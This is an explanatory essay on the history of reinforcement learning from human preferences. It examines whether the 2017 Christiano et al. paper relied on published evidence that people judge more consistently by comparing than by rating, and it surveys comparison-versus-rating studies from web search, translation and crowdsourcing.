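# Did early deep reward-learning papers cite evidence on human judgment for using comparisons?

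## Comparison labels, ratings and what a citation can show

Reinforcement learning trains a program, called the agent, by trial and error. The agent acts, receives a number called the reward, and adjusts its behaviour to increase the total reward. This works well when somebody can write the rule that produces the reward, as in a video game with a score. It works badly for a task like scrambling an egg, because nobody knows how to turn a robot's sensor readings into a measure of success. To handle such tasks, Christiano, Leike and colleagues (2017) at OpenAI and DeepMind, in *Deep Reinforcement Learning from Human Preferences*, had people watch pairs of short video clips of an agent and choose the better one. The agent learned from those choices. Lambert (2025), in *Reinforcement Learning from Human Feedback*, treats their paper as the primary early reference for the technique that OpenAI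 later used to train ChatGPT.

"Deep Reinforcement Learning from Human Preferences" (2017) asked people to choose between two clips rather than score each one. By then, researchers in information retrieval, crowdsourcing and psychology had reported that people often judge more consistently when they compare than when they score. The paper cites none of those reports. It justifies comparisons by its authors' own experience of collecting answers from people, and supports this with no study of human judgment. It is harder to tell where the design came from, because authors leave out some of what influenced them and cite a good deal that did not.

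### From a person's choice to a reward

A comparison label records which of two items a person thinks is better, sometimes with "equal" or "cannot tell" as further options. A rating, or absolute score, is a score a person gives to one item on its own. A comparison label can be a number too. Lambert describes a five-point scale that runs from "A is much better" to "B is much better", and a 4 on that scale is a comparison label because the person is comparing two items. Developers can also turn ratings into comparisons by pairing a high-scoring answer with a lower-scoring one.

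A deep reinforcement learning agent may need thousands of hours of experience, which is too much for people to label in full. Christiano and colleagues therefore trained a reward model, a function fitted to human labels that scores behaviour and serves as the reward. Their system runs three processes at once. The agent acts and learns from the reward model's latest scores. The software cuts pairs of trajectory segments, short stretches of observations and actions, from recordings of the agent and shows them to a person as clips of one or two seconds. A training program adjusts the reward model to fit all the labels so far. People gave feedback on less than 1% of the agent's interactions.

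The fitting step needs a link between scores, which the model produces, and choices, which the person makes. The Bradley–Terry model supplies it. The reward model assigns a score to every step of a clip; let $R_1$ and $R_2$ be the sums of those scores over the two clips. Then

$$P(\text{clip 1 preferred}) = \frac{e^{R_1}}{e^{R_1}+e^{R_2}} = \frac{1}{1+e^{-(R_1-R_2)}}.$$

Suppose the sums are 2 for the first clip and 1 for the second. Since $e^2$ is about 7.39 and $e^1$ about 2.72, the formula gives a probability of 7.39 / 10.11, or 0.73, that the person chooses the first clip. If they do, the loss (the penalty that training tries to reduce) is the negative natural logarithm of that probability, 0.31. If they choose the second clip, the loss is −ln 0.27, or 1.31, and training adjusts the model's parameters more strongly to shrink or reverse the gap between the sums. An "equal" label puts half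 the weight on each outcome, so the loss here is 0.81. It would fall to its minimum of 0.69 if the two sums matched. The software discards pairs that the person cannot compare.

Christiano and colleagues allow for mistakes by assuming that the person answers at random 10% of the time. This lowers the 0.73 only to 0.71, but it keeps every prediction between 0.05 and 0.95, so one careless answer on a pair where one option is clearly better cannot produce a very large loss.

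Only the difference between the sums enters the formula. If both sums rise by 10, to 12 and 11, the probability is still 0.73. Comparison labels therefore don't determine the zero point of the reward, and Christiano and colleagues rescale the model's output to a mean of zero before the agent trains on it. The missing zero point is harmless for most purposes, but *Models of human preference for learning reward functions*, a 2022 paper on what such labels can reveal, identifies an exception in tasks where an episode can end early. In these tasks, a constant bonus on every step makes long episodes worth more than short ones, so two reward functions can predict identical labels but have different best behaviours. The 2017 experiments avoided this problem because Christiano and colleagues had removed variable-length episodes for another reason, which was that the timing of an episode's end gave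 away information about the task.

The same arithmetic explains why comparisons might be steadier than ratings. Suppose a rater scores two clips 6 and 7 on Monday and, in a stricter mood, 4 and 5 on Tuesday. Both scores drop by two points, but the second clip is still rated higher. If the rater had scored the first clip only on Monday and the second only on Tuesday, the scores would be 6 and 5, and ranking the clips by those scores would put them in the wrong order.

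This argument describes a possible rater. Only measurement can show how often real people drift in this way, and whether their comparisons stay the same while they do. Comparisons also have drawbacks. Choosing the better clip produces the same label whether the rater would have scored the two clips 6 and 7 or 1 and 10. A person may also prefer A to B, B to C, and C to A, which no set of scores can reproduce.

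### Four reasons for asking people to compare

Authors who use comparison labels have offered four different arguments for them, which call for different evidence.

The feasibility reason is that people can compare behaviours even when they can neither write a reward function nor demonstrate the task. Supporting it requires an agent that learns such a task from labels. Christiano and colleagues trained a simulated one-legged robot to do backflips using 900 comparisons, which they made themselves in less than an hour. Lambert makes the related point that, with language models, it is far easier to tell a good answer from a bad one than to write a good one. Neither point favours comparisons over ratings, though, because someone who can recognise a backflip can also score it out of ten.

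The ease reason is the claim that comparing takes a person less effort than rating. Evidence for it has to come from people who do both with the same material, while somebody records their time or asks how hard they found it. The contractors in the 2017 experiments took three to five seconds over an average pair, but that doesn't show whether comparing is easier without a matching figure for rating the same clips. Even if comparing is quicker per label, it may be slower per clip, because ten clips need ten ratings but form 45 possible pairs.

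The consistency argument for comparisons is that they agree better than ratings, across people or over time. These are different kinds of agreement, since two raters may each repeat their own answers and still disagree with each other. A fair test also needs to measure agreement the same way for ratings and comparisons. One way is to have people rate a set of items and also compare them in pairs, derive an order from each person's ratings, and count how often two people's derived orders agree on a pair and how often their direct choices do.

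The last reason is that a model is easier to fit to comparisons than to scores, whoever supplies them. This can be tested without human subjects, and Christiano and colleagues did so with a program that knew the true reward and could give either comparisons or scores. On the simulated robots, a reward model that predicted comparisons worked much better than one that predicted scores. They suggest this was probably because the size of the rewards varied so much. On Atari games, neither was consistently better. Because the program never tires or changes its standards, the result is not evidence about how people judge.

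An author needs measurements of people who both compare and rate only when claiming that comparisons are easier or more consistent than ratings. Such published measurements, whether of agreement, consistency, speed or effort, are human-judgment evidence. A reader can fairly ask for evidence when an author writes that people compare more consistently than they score, because that is a factual claim about people. Arguments based only on feasibility or fitting don't need these measurements.

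### What a citation can show

Authors cite work for many reasons, and three matter for this history. The first is to credit a method, as Christiano and colleagues do when they attribute the formula above to a 1952 article by Ralph Bradley and Milton Terry. The second is to acknowledge a precedent, as they do with papers by Riad Akrour, Aaron Wilson and their co-authors, who had already worked on learning behaviour from preferences. The third is to give evidence for a claim about how people judge. Researchers who classify citations draw similar distinctions. *SemanticCite* (2025) separates "method", "motivation" and "background", and *Exploring the applicability of Large Language Models to citation context analysis* (2024) distinguishes using somebody's method or theory from appealing to evidence.

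The subject of a cited work does not determine why it is cited. Christiano and colleagues cite a 1957 article by the psychologist Roger Shepard for a general rule of choice, of which their formula is a special case. This is clear from the sentence containing the citation, but a reader who only counted psychology titles in the reference list might classify the article as evidence on human judgment. The classification manual in *Exploring the applicability of Large Language Models to citation context analysis* also starts with the sentence that contains the citation, then moves to the neighbouring sentences and then to the whole paragraph.

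*Citation Classification for Behavioral Analysis of a Scientific Field* (2016) distinguishes citations that are essential to understanding a paper's contribution from those that only position the paper within a wider field. This distinction matters for precedents because an author can cite an earlier group as the source of a procedure or only mention it in a list of related work, and only the first kind of citation shows where the procedure came from.

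Even a clear citation is weak proof of influence. *Status drives how we cite* (2020) reports a survey that asked authors how much individual references had affected their research choices. They said that 53.6% of the references had a minor influence at most. The estimated chance that a reference had a major influence rose with its citation count, but only from 6.2% for a work with one citation to 20.6% for a work with 10,000.

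A missing citation also doesn't prove that an influence was absent. In *Problems of citation analysis*, MacRoberts and MacRoberts (2010) studied the content of biogeography articles and found that most of the influence on them went uncited. Machine-learning authors may cite differently, so the proportion may not hold for them. Even so, the result is enough reason not to conclude from a missing citation that they did not know of the evidence.

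The remaining evidence is the authors' own account of what influenced them. *Measuring academic influence* (2015) defends relying on this account, arguing that the people who wrote a paper are best placed to say which references shaped it. It concedes that they can overstate or understate a reference's influence, for instance by feeling obliged to credit a popular work. An explicit statement such as "we chose this because" therefore deserves more weight than the contents of a reference list. It can still be incomplete, because people forget what first gave them an idea and some findings become so familiar that nobody thinks to cite them.

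### Motivation, indirect influence and independent arrival

Human-judgment evidence *motivated* the 2017 design if the authors knew of such evidence and chose comparisons partly because of it. A sentence in the paper that cites the evidence as a reason would show this, as would a design note or an email from before the experiments. An interview years later would be weaker evidence, because the authors could have read the literature after choosing the design.

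*Indirect influence* is also possible. The evidence may have persuaded earlier researchers to use comparisons, and the 2017 team may then have adopted their method or software without knowing the research behind it. This is harder to document because it requires a source in which the earlier researchers give human-judgment evidence as their reason for using comparisons, and sources in which each later group reports taking the design from the one before. If any of these is missing, the record shows only that the designs are similar.

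*Independent arrival* means that the authors came to favour comparisons through their own reasoning or trials, without relying on human-judgment evidence either directly or through such a chain. They need not have been first, and they may have read earlier work. A team could borrow the format of its questions from an earlier paper and still arrive independently at the reason for using it, by finding that people handle those questions better than scores. Independent arrival is the hardest of the three to document because it is partly a negative claim. The best record would be laboratory notes that show the team trying ratings, running into trouble and switching to comparisons, together with the authors' testimony about what they had read by then. The published statement that they found comparisons easier for people is good evidence for the trials, but it does not by itself show what made them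 think of comparisons in the first place.

The design could have come from three sources. The authors may have acted on research on human judgment that had shown the advantages of comparing. They may have taken comparisons from earlier work in preference-based reinforcement learning, a field that from about 2011 studied how agents can learn from preferences instead of numerical rewards. Or they may have worked it out themselves, by reasoning about the problem and trying things out with people. More than one of these could be true, since the format, the formula and the stated reason may each have a different source.

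## What the 2017 paper says about comparisons and whom it cites

The 2017 paper contains some of the evidence about where the design came from. Christiano and colleagues explain in two sentences why they asked for comparisons instead of scores, and they credit earlier researchers for several parts of the method. The strength of those two sentences as evidence depends partly on what the labellers did and who they were.

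### What the labellers did

Christiano and colleagues ran experiments on eight simulated robot tasks and seven Atari games. People answered 700 questions for each robot task and 5,500 for each game. At three to five seconds per answer, that takes 35 to 58 minutes per robot task and at least four and a half hours per game. The team estimated that 5,000 answers would cost about $36 at the US minimum wage, compared with about $25 for the computing in one Atari run.

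Christiano and colleagues instructed contractors to pick the clip "in which better things happen" and to judge only what they saw in it, according to the instructions printed in an appendix. Contractors clicked "tie" if the clips looked about the same and "can't tell" if they could not follow what was happening. Before comparing Atari clips, they had to play the game for five minutes, because a short clip often makes little sense to someone who has never played.

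Each task also had its own guide. For Hopper, a one-legged robot, the first priority was that the robot's centre should move to the right. If two robots were roughly level on that, the one with the higher centre won. For Ant, a four-legged robot, standing upright came first, and speed to the right only broke ties. These rules rank two clips without scoring either. To score a single Hopper clip out of ten, a contractor would have needed to know how much height makes up for a given loss of forward movement, which the guide doesn't specify. The team could have written a scoring guide instead, describing what deserves a 3 or an 8. Since contractors had a rule for comparing and none for scoring, if their comparisons agreed, some of that agreement came from the rule.

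For most of the tasks, the labels came from contractors who did not know the environments. One author labelled two of the robot tasks, Reacher and Cheetah, because time was short. The authors also gave all the feedback for the three behaviours that had no reward function to check against: the backflip, a two-legged robot running on one leg (800 comparisons), and a car in the game Enduro staying level with the other cars instead of passing them (about 1,300).

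The software trained three copies of the reward model on different samples of the labels, drew about ten candidate pairs for every one it needed, and showed the contractors the pairs on which the three predictions differed most. Many of the pairs they saw were therefore ones on which the reward model's predictions were uncertain. People may judge such pairs less consistently than random ones, so even if the paper had reported how often the contractors agreed, that rate might not have applied to random pairs.

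The 2017 paper does examine how clip length affects the time people take to judge. People took a while to work out what was happening in very short clips, but with longer clips the time rose roughly in proportion to the length. The team adjusted the task to suit the labellers by using the shortest clips for which that proportion held. The paper gives no figures for this, and the observation covers only comparisons.

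### The two sentences about scores

In the introduction to their June 2017 arXiv preprint, Christiano and colleagues write that they found comparisons "easier for humans to provide in some domains" and equally useful for learning what people prefer. Their claim about ease is limited, since "some domains" implies that comparing was no easier in others. The quoted sentence includes no citation or data.

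The fuller statement comes much later, in the section on ablations, which are experiments that remove or replace one part of a system to see how much it matters. There the authors write that their "main motivation" for collecting comparisons was that they found it "much easier for humans to provide consistent comparisons than consistent absolute scores". They say the difference was greatest on the robot tasks and the new behaviours such as the backflip. This sentence has no citation or data either.

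The 2017 paper combines two reasons for using comparisons, ease and consistency, by reporting that people found it easier to be consistent when making comparisons. It doesn't specify whether "consistent" means that different people agree or that one person's answers stay the same over time. The word could also mean that a person's answers all fit a single reward function, or that they match the task's true reward, which the team knew for most of its experiments.

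It is also unclear who had tried scoring. The contractors' instructions cover only pairs of clips, and every result with human labels in the paper comes from comparisons. If people did score clips, they did it outside the reported experiments, most likely in early trials. The paper mentions early experiments elsewhere, for example ones that had shown several adjustments to the reward model to be helpful. For the backflip and the other new behaviours, where the paper reports that the difference was especially large, the only labellers it mentions are its authors. So the "humans" who struggled to score consistently on those tasks may have been a few researchers.

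When a few researchers notice that their own scores drift, they learn something about those scores, but this is weak evidence about people in general. Nobody else can check it without knowing how many people scored how many clips and on what scale. The sentence is much better evidence of the team's reasoning, because the authors state their main reason in the past tense and attribute it to something they had found.

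The preprint's introduction also gives the feasibility reason in a list of aims, but as an argument for human feedback in general, not for comparisons over scores.

Some results bear indirectly on how good the comparisons were. On the robot tasks, a human label was between half as useful and just as useful as a synthetic label, meaning an answer from a program that knows the true reward. The exception was Ant, where human labels did better, apparently because of the instruction to prefer an upright robot. On the Atari games, 5,500 human comparisons often did about as well as 3,300 synthetic ones. In the preprint, Christiano and colleagues suggest three possible causes for the shortfall on Atari: labelling mistakes, inconsistency between contractors on the same run, and the uneven rate at which contractors worked. So they suspected that people's comparisons also disagreed, but they did not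 measure by how much. They also trained only one agent per task on human labels, so some of the gap could be chance variation between training runs. And since they report no agent trained on human scores, there is no way to tell from the paper whether scores would have done worse.

### Differences between the versions

The conference version, which appeared at NIPS (now NeurIPS) in December 2017, keeps the "main motivation" sentence word for word but omits the introduction's sentence about ease. The omission is weak evidence that the authors had stopped believing that sentence, because they shortened the whole introduction for the conference and dropped the list of aims that contained the feasibility reason. They also cut the remark about inconsistent contractors, so the conference version includes the claim that people compare consistently but not the hint that they sometimes did not.

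Both versions discuss TAMER, an earlier system by W. Bradley Knox and Peter Stone that also learns a reward function from human feedback. In the preprint, Christiano and colleagues distinguish their work from TAMER mainly by the difficulty of the tasks. In the conference version, they add that TAMER "learns from ratings rather than comparisons", but they do not say why this difference matters or cite anything to show that it does.

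Other changes don't affect the labels. For example, the abstract by Christiano and colleagues on the proceedings website gives the share of interactions that people labelled as about 0.1%, while the paper itself gives "less than 1%".

The preprint also exists in more than one version. In one, Christiano and colleagues credit the formula that links scores to choices to R. Duncan Luce and Roger Shepard, and liken it to Arpad Elo's rating system for chess players, but do not mention Bradley and Terry. The other version has the same formula and adds a citation to Bradley and Terry's 1952 article. The version without that citation looks like the earlier draft, because the other preprint version and the conference version share several additions, including a second paper on TAMER and another name in the acknowledgements. If so, the team used the Bradley–Terry formula before it credited Bradley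 and Terry. They may have known the article all along, or a reader of the draft may have pointed it out. Either way, the reference list at any one time did not fully show what the method was based on.

### The 45 references

The fuller preprint lists 45 references. The conference version cites 41 of them, leaving out Elo's book, a paper on cooperative inverse reinforcement learning, and two papers on training agents with human feedback. The table sorts all 45 by why they are cited, based on the sentence containing the citation. Several works are cited more than once, and the table counts each only under its first use.

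| What the authors cite the works for | Works |
|---|---|
| Earlier reinforcement learning from human ratings, rankings or preferences | 12 |
| Deep reinforcement learning results, algorithms, software and test environments | 9 |
| Learning from demonstrations, and related methods in large neural networks | 6 |
| The formula that turns scores into choice probabilities | 4 |
| Other experiments in which people train an agent by giving it feedback | 4 |
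| Using human preferences to optimise things outside reinforcement learning | 4 |
| The danger of giving an AI system the wrong goal | 3 |
| How to choose which questions to put to a person | 2 |
| Cooperative inverse reinforcement learning | 1 |

None of the 45 cited works is a study of the quality of crowdsourced labels, the reliability of rating scales, or relevance judgments, which are assessments that information-retrieval researchers collect of how well a document answers a search query. The conference's subject keywords for the paper by Christiano and colleagues also omit crowdsourcing and human judgment, though they include "Ranking and Preference Learning", robotics and game playing.

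Of the works the 2017 paper cites, those behind its formula come closest to psychology. Luce's book is a theoretical analysis of how individuals choose. Shepard's article appeared in *Psychometrika*, and Bradley and Terry's in a statistics journal. But the 2017 paper cites these works for a step that comes after the decision to collect comparisons, and the formula works equally well whether people are better or worse at comparing than at scoring.

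Only two of the credits that "Deep Reinforcement Learning from Human Preferences" gives to earlier reinforcement learning papers go beyond a mention in a list. It says that its way of collecting feedback "closely follows" a 2012 paper by Aaron Wilson, Alan Fern and Prasad Tadepalli, and that its algorithm takes the same basic approach as two papers by Riad Akrour and his co-authors. These credits cover the format of the questions and the general plan of learning from the answers, but not the claim about consistency. Wilson's experiments could hardly have supported that claim because, as Christiano and colleagues point out, the feedback was synthetic, drawn from the Wilson paper's own statistical model and not from people making comparisons.

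The 2017 paper also explains how its method differs from that of Akrour's group, which had asked people to compare whole trajectories (complete runs of the agent). By using short clips instead, the 2017 team collected about a hundred times as many comparisons for less than ten times as much human time. This saving is a reason to use short clips rather than long ones, and it would apply just as well if people rated the clips instead of comparing them.

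The sentence that introduces this earlier work refers to reinforcement learning from human "ratings or rankings" without distinguishing between the two. One of the papers it lists, *Score-based inverse reinforcement learning* (2016), by Layla El Asri, Bilal Piot, Matthieu Geist, Romain Laroche and Olivier Pietquin, uses scores, as its title indicates. Pietquin and Piot are also the first two people the 2017 team thanks for reading drafts, so the team was in touch with researchers who had recently published a score-based method and must have known that scores were a serious alternative. The acknowledgement does not show what Pietquin and Piot thought of comparisons. They presumably read the drafts after the team had settled the design, so their comments are more likely to have affected how the team explained the choice than the choice itself.

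The 2017 paper cites the four works outside reinforcement learning together in one clause, as examples of optimising with human preferences. They include Picbreeder, a website where people evolve pictures, and a paper by Eric Brochu and his co-authors on designing animations. The 2017 paper takes no finding about judgment from either. Sorting the references by use shows only how the 2017 paper used each one. These works, like the earlier reinforcement learning papers, may still contain observations about how people judge, or cite others who made them.

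### The test with synthetic scores

The only experiment in the paper that sets comparisons against scores is the one behind the fitting reason, in which a program supplied both. In the score condition, which Christiano and colleagues call "target", the reward model had to predict the true total reward of each clip. If $R_i$ is the true total for clip $i$ and $\hat{R}_i$ is the model's prediction, training minimises the mean squared error over $N$ clips:

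$$\text{loss} = \frac{1}{N}\sum_{i=1}^{N}\left(\hat{R}_i - R_i\right)^2.$$

The 2017 paper used 700 synthetic labels on the robot tasks and averaged results over five training runs. On Atari, it used 5,500 synthetic labels and averaged results over three runs, except for the score condition in the game BeamRider, which had two runs.

The authors suspect that widely varying reward sizes put scores at a disadvantage on the robot tasks, and the formula shows how this can happen. Suppose one clip has a true total of 100 and the model predicts 90, giving a squared error of 100. For another clip, the true total is 1 and the model predicts 2. The squared error is only 1, even though the prediction is wrong by a factor of two. Training therefore mostly corrects the first prediction, which was already nearly right, and the model may never learn to tell a clip worth 1 from a clip worth 2. Comparison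 labels avoid this problem because the program gives the same answer, "the second is better", for a pair worth 1 and 2 as for a pair worth 1 and 100.

The Atari results fit this explanation. In the games, the team had clipped every reward to between −1 and 1, so the model effectively had to predict only whether a reward was positive or negative. Under these conditions, comparisons worked better in some games and scores in others. The authors note that clipping would not have worked for the robots, because those tasks depend on the relative size of rewards.

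The experiment is a poor guide to how well a model would fit scores given by people. A person who rates clips out of ten cannot give one clip a score a thousand times larger than another, so the scale would remove much of the problem with the synthetic scores. Human ratings might therefore have been easier to learn from than the true totals were. But human ratings would lack the exactness of the program's scores, and if raters drifted as much as the paper's remark about consistency suggests, their ratings might have been worse. The experiment doesn't show which effect is larger.

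The team could have tested this directly by having contractors score 700 clips for one of the robot tasks and fitting the reward model to those scores. Even if scoring a clip took as long as comparing a pair, the scoring would have taken only about an hour of one person's time per task.

The authors' main stated reason for using comparisons is that people are more consistent when making them. They then write that it "nevertheless" seems important to understand how comparisons affect performance, so in their account the experiment was a check on a decision they had made for another reason. The result only partly supports the phrase "equally useful" in the preprint's introduction. The phrase fairly describes the Atari games, where neither kind of label won overall, but comparisons were clearly more useful on the robot tasks.

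### How much the missing citation proves

The 2017 paper makes a factual claim about how people judge, gives it as the main reason for using comparisons, and cites nothing for it. The missing citation is not enough to conclude that its authors did not know the research on the subject.

Limited space might explain a missing citation in the conference version, from which the team removed four references. It does not explain why neither sentence about scores has a citation in the longer preprint, which had room for a comparison of the formula with chess ratings and an appendix of instructions for contractors, including which arrow keys to press.

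The other objection is that it may have been common knowledge that people compare more consistently than they score, and authors don't cite a source for what they expect every reader to accept. The conference has published three reviews of the paper by Christiano and colleagues, and none of the reviewers asks for evidence on this point. Two complain that the method adds too little to earlier work on learning from preferences. The third suspects that people respond to something more like the long-run value of a situation than to its immediate reward, but this concerns what a preference means, and the reviewer doesn't object to asking for preferences. The reviews are equally compatible with everybody taking the advantage of comparisons for granted and with the reviewers caring about the algorithm and giving the labels little thought.

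The paper's wording counts somewhat against the common-knowledge explanation. In one version of the preprint, the authors call the choice formula "a standard modeling assumption in preference learning", so they could say when they considered something generally accepted. But they write "we found" about consistency. People do not usually write that they found something if they think their readers already know it, although a team can also confirm what it had read or heard before.

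The 2017 paper also cites Shepard's 1957 article and Luce's book, so its authors were willing to cite older work and work from outside machine learning. If they wanted support for the claim about consistency and knew of a study that supplied it, they had no evident reason to leave it out. This argument is limited, though, because they had to credit the source of a formula used in their method, but were not obliged to cite anything for a remark about why they preferred one kind of question to another. Citing Shepard and Luce also doesn't require wide reading in psychology, because anyone working on preference learning would meet those names along with the formula.

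"Deep Reinforcement Learning from Human Preferences" makes several other claims about human judgment without citing evidence. It says that raters have a constant chance of making an error, even when one clip is far better than the other, and its reward model therefore assumes that 10% of answers are given at random. It also says that people need time to take in a short clip, and that longer clips of Atari games are often easier to compare because they give more context. The lack of a citation for the claim about consistency is therefore not an exception. The team seems to have relied on its own observations of its labellers and reported them in a sentence or two.

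The 2017 paper cites nothing in support of any of its claims about labellers, so the missing citation is weaker evidence about what the team had read. Suppose a reader starts with even odds that the team relied on published evidence about judgment, and assumes that a team that had not relied on it would never cite it. If teams that rely on such evidence cite it 90% of the time, finding no citation lowers the probability from 50% to about 9%. If they cite it only 30% of the time, the probability falls to about 41%. These citation rates are invented, but the lower one is more realistic for this team and closer to what MacRoberts and MacRoberts found in biogeography, where most influences went uncited.

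The six authors wrote that they chose comparisons because of their own experience with people. That sentence is the main reason to think evidence on human judgment was not their stated motive. The absence of a citation supports this slightly. It is unclear from the paper whether any of them had also read, or heard from a colleague, that people compare more reliably than they rate.

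## The case that research on human judgment was the source

Any of the six authors could have found plenty of published evidence before June 2017. Researchers in web search, machine translation and crowdsourcing (collecting small pieces of work from many people online) had measured how people perform when they compare and when they rate. Most of the results favoured comparing, and several showed that people were more consistent when comparing, which is the main reason the 2017 paper gives for using comparisons.

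Christiano and colleagues do not say they relied on this research, and the researchers who did the studies published them too early to claim any influence on the 2017 paper. As a result, no one has been identified who argues that the paper borrowed directly from the research. The best case for that view has to rest on what the studies found and how easily a machine-learning researcher could have come across them.

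### Web pages and translations

Carterette, Bennett and colleagues (2008), in *Here or There*, tested six Microsoft employees experienced in judging web pages. The team took 51 queries from the logs of Microsoft's search engine and collected the top five pages from each of three search engines, about 12 different pages per query. For some queries, an assessor gave each page one of five labels, from "Bad" to "Perfect". For others, the assessor saw two pages side by side and chose the more relevant one, sometimes with the option of saying it was definitely better. Nobody saw the same query twice, so an assessor's comparisons could not repeat ratings they had already given.

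To compare agreement on labels with agreement on direct choices, the team converted the labels into choices. If an assessor labelled page A "Good" and page B "Fair", that counted as choosing A. If both pages had the same label, the choice was treated as a coin toss. Over all the pairs, two assessors agreed on about 64% of the choices derived from labels and about 74% of the direct choices. The difference was highly statistically significant, but the test treated thousands of pairs as independent observations even though only six people had judged them.

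The result also depends on the coin toss. The team found that direct choices would still do better if assessors agreed on as many as 70% of the tied pairs, but that labels would do better if they agreed on more than 80%. Agreement that high seems unlikely, because two pages with the same label are presumably hard to separate, and the assessors agreed on only 74% of pairs in general.

Comparing was also faster. The median comparison took 2.87 seconds, and the median rating took 6.33. This was partly because the preferred page stayed on the screen for the next comparison, so the assessors already knew it. When a page appeared for the first time, a comparison took 3.89 seconds, still well below the time for a rating. The assessors also rarely contradicted themselves. If they preferred A to B and B to C, they preferred A to C more than 99% of the time.

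Translation researchers had run a larger test a year earlier, described in *(Meta-) Evaluation of Machine Translation* (Callison-Burch, Fordyce and colleagues, 2007). More than 100 people spent 330 hours judging translations between English and four other languages. Judges in such evaluations normally gave each translation a score from 1 to 5 for fluency and another for how much of the meaning it kept. The organisers had noticed that judges found it hard to agree on these scores and many seemed to use them only to put translations in order. So they also asked judges to rank up to five translations of the same sentence, with ties allowed.

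Each judge saw 10% of the items twice, and the organisers drew 40% from a pool that all the judges shared, which let them check whether judges repeated their own answers and agreed with each other. Both kinds of agreement were higher with ranking. According to the bibliography *Manual Metrics*, David Vilar and his co-authors argued at the same workshop for comparing translation systems two at a time, which also raised both kinds of agreement.

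### Crowdsourcing and questionnaires

*When is it Better to Compare than to Score?*, a 2014 Berkeley preprint by Shah, Parekh and colleagues, covers the widest range of tasks. It reports seven experiments on Amazon Mechanical Turk, a website where people do small tasks for pay. Each experiment had 100 workers, and the software randomly assigned each worker either to give numbers or to say which of two items had the larger number. The researchers then turned the numbers into comparisons, counting a tie as half an error.

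| Task | Errors when comparing | Errors when rating | Median time comparing | Median time rating |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Judging taglines for a product | 29% | 31% | 251 s | 342 s |
| Estimating the areas of circles | 6% | 18% | 98 s | 181 s |
| Counting spelling mistakes | 40% | 46% | 144 s | 525 s |
| Guessing ages from photographs | 13% | 17% | 31 s | 70 s |
| Estimating distances between cities | 17% | 46% | 84 s | 305 s |
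| Judging the pitch of piano notes | 20% | 31% | 66 s | 134 s |
| Judging the relevance of image search results | 22% | 27% | 105 s | 185 s |

For taglines and search results, which have no correct answer, "errors" means the share of answers on which workers disagreed with each other. The times are for a whole task, so they do not show how long one answer took. Comparisons did better than ratings in all seven experiments, but by very different amounts. Ratings put 46% of the city distances in the wrong order, and comparisons put 17% in the wrong order. For taglines the gap was only two percentage points, which could be chance with about 50 workers on each version.

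If people compared two items by privately scoring each one and checking which score was higher, comparisons derived from a worker's scores should be as good as the ones the worker makes directly. Shah and colleagues conclude from these results that people do not compare in this way. They also mention that others have often found comparing easier than scoring, citing an article in an economics journal and a 2005 article in *Psychological Review*, "Absolute identification by relative judgment", by the psychologists Neil Stewart, Gordon Brown and Nick Chater.

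Researchers who study emotion and the use of computers had reached a similar view. *Ratings are Overrated!* (2015), a short review, points out that two people with the same experience of a device may describe it differently, one as "very easy" to use and the other as "extremely easy", because they understand the labels differently. Its main experimental support is a 2011 study by Yannakakis and Hallam, which compared ratings and rankings from the same participants in two datasets. The ratings were less consistent and depended more on the order in which participants had encountered the items. The review openly argues against ratings and reports no new experiment, so it is better evidence that the view was in print by 2015 than that the view was correct.

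### How the findings could have reached the 2017 team

Some of this work dealt with nearly the same statistical problem as the 2017 paper. Shah and colleagues analyse how accurately the Bradley–Terry model recovers hidden scores from comparisons. Their preprint contains both the measurements and the mathematics, and anyone looking for ways to fit that model to answers from paid workers could have found it.

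They could also have found *Pairwise Ranking Aggregation in a Crowdsourced Setting* (Chen, Bennett and colleagues, 2013), which extends the Bradley–Terry model to allow for careless workers and tries it on 12,728 comparisons in which 624 people judged which of two texts was harder to read. Its introduction describes comparisons as easier and faster to obtain than graded labels and less prone to error. The paper does not test this, but cites *Here or There* in the same discussion. By 2013, then, the advantage of comparisons had become an assumption in work on learning from crowds.

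Researchers had shared data as well as findings. *A Test Collection of Preference Judgments* (Carterette, Bennett and Chapelle, 2008) released comparisons of search results from LETOR, a public dataset for training ranking programs, and offered them as a starting point for research on learning. *Here or There* seems to have been well known in its own field, since the conference that published it gave it an honourable mention for its Test of Time award in 2018.

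Someone on the 2017 team could have picked up the idea of using comparisons at a conference or from a colleague, without reading any of these papers. The draft essay *Rankings Versus Ratings* reports that several speakers at a 2015 conference on decision theory described rankings and preferences as often more "human" than ratings. A remark like this could have led the team to try comparisons and would have left them with nothing obvious to cite. This version of the borrowing argument best explains the missing citation, but it is also the hardest to check.

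The same essay is evidence that not everyone had already accepted the advantage of comparisons, because its writer found the speakers' theme surprising. *Ratings are Overrated!* reports that more than 80% of the papers with quantitative assessments at the leading human–computer interaction conference in 2014 used rating questionnaires. Many researchers who worked with human judgments every day were still asking for scores, so a team that knew of the advantage could not assume that its readers did too.

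### Results that favoured ratings

The research did not recommend comparisons for every purpose, partly because they can require many more judgments than ratings do. Fifteen web pages need 15 ratings but form 105 pairs. At the median speeds in *Here or There*, rating the pages takes about a minute and a half, and comparing every pair takes about five minutes. Carterette and colleagues cut this to about 40 comparisons, or just under two minutes, by dropping any page that an assessor had marked "Bad" and by inferring some answers from others. The inference was safe because their assessors rarely gave circular preferences, such as preferring A to B, B to C and C to A.

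Chen and colleagues reduced the number of comparisons in another way, by letting an algorithm choose the next pair and the person who should judge it. With about 400 comparisons, roughly 3% of the total, they reached 90% of their best accuracy. But their best ordering ranked only about 68% of document pairs correctly, and 90% of that is about 62%, while a random ordering would get 50%. The number of comparisons is less of a problem for a reward model, which doesn't need a complete ranking of clips because it can score clips that nobody has judged.

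Another objection was that a comparison doesn't record how much better one item is. Carterette and colleagues tried to capture this by letting some assessors say they "definitely" preferred a page. When one assessor did so, a second assessor also "definitely" preferred that page only 25% of the time if it was on one side of the screen and 13% if it was on the other. The team concluded that people did not use the word consistently. But it did carry some information, since in their data the second assessor picked the same page 81% to 87% of the time after a "definite" choice, compared with about 72% after an ordinary one.

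*Ratings are Overrated!* argues instead that the extra information in ratings is partly an illusion. A rater who uses the labels 3, 4 and 5 has not said that the steps between them are equal, but averaging the numbers assumes they are. This is a fair warning about averages, but an agent that must choose between a small certain gain and a large risky one still needs to know how much better the large one is. The Bradley–Terry model infers this from how often people choose each item, with a bigger majority implying a bigger gap.

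Shah and colleagues examined the loss of information mathematically. Suppose that people give $n$ ratings, spread evenly over $d$ items, and that the random error in a rating has standard deviation $\sigma_c$. Each item then gets $n/d$ ratings, and averaging them leaves an expected squared error per item of

$$\frac{\sigma_c^2}{n/d} = \frac{d\,\sigma_c^2}{n}.$$

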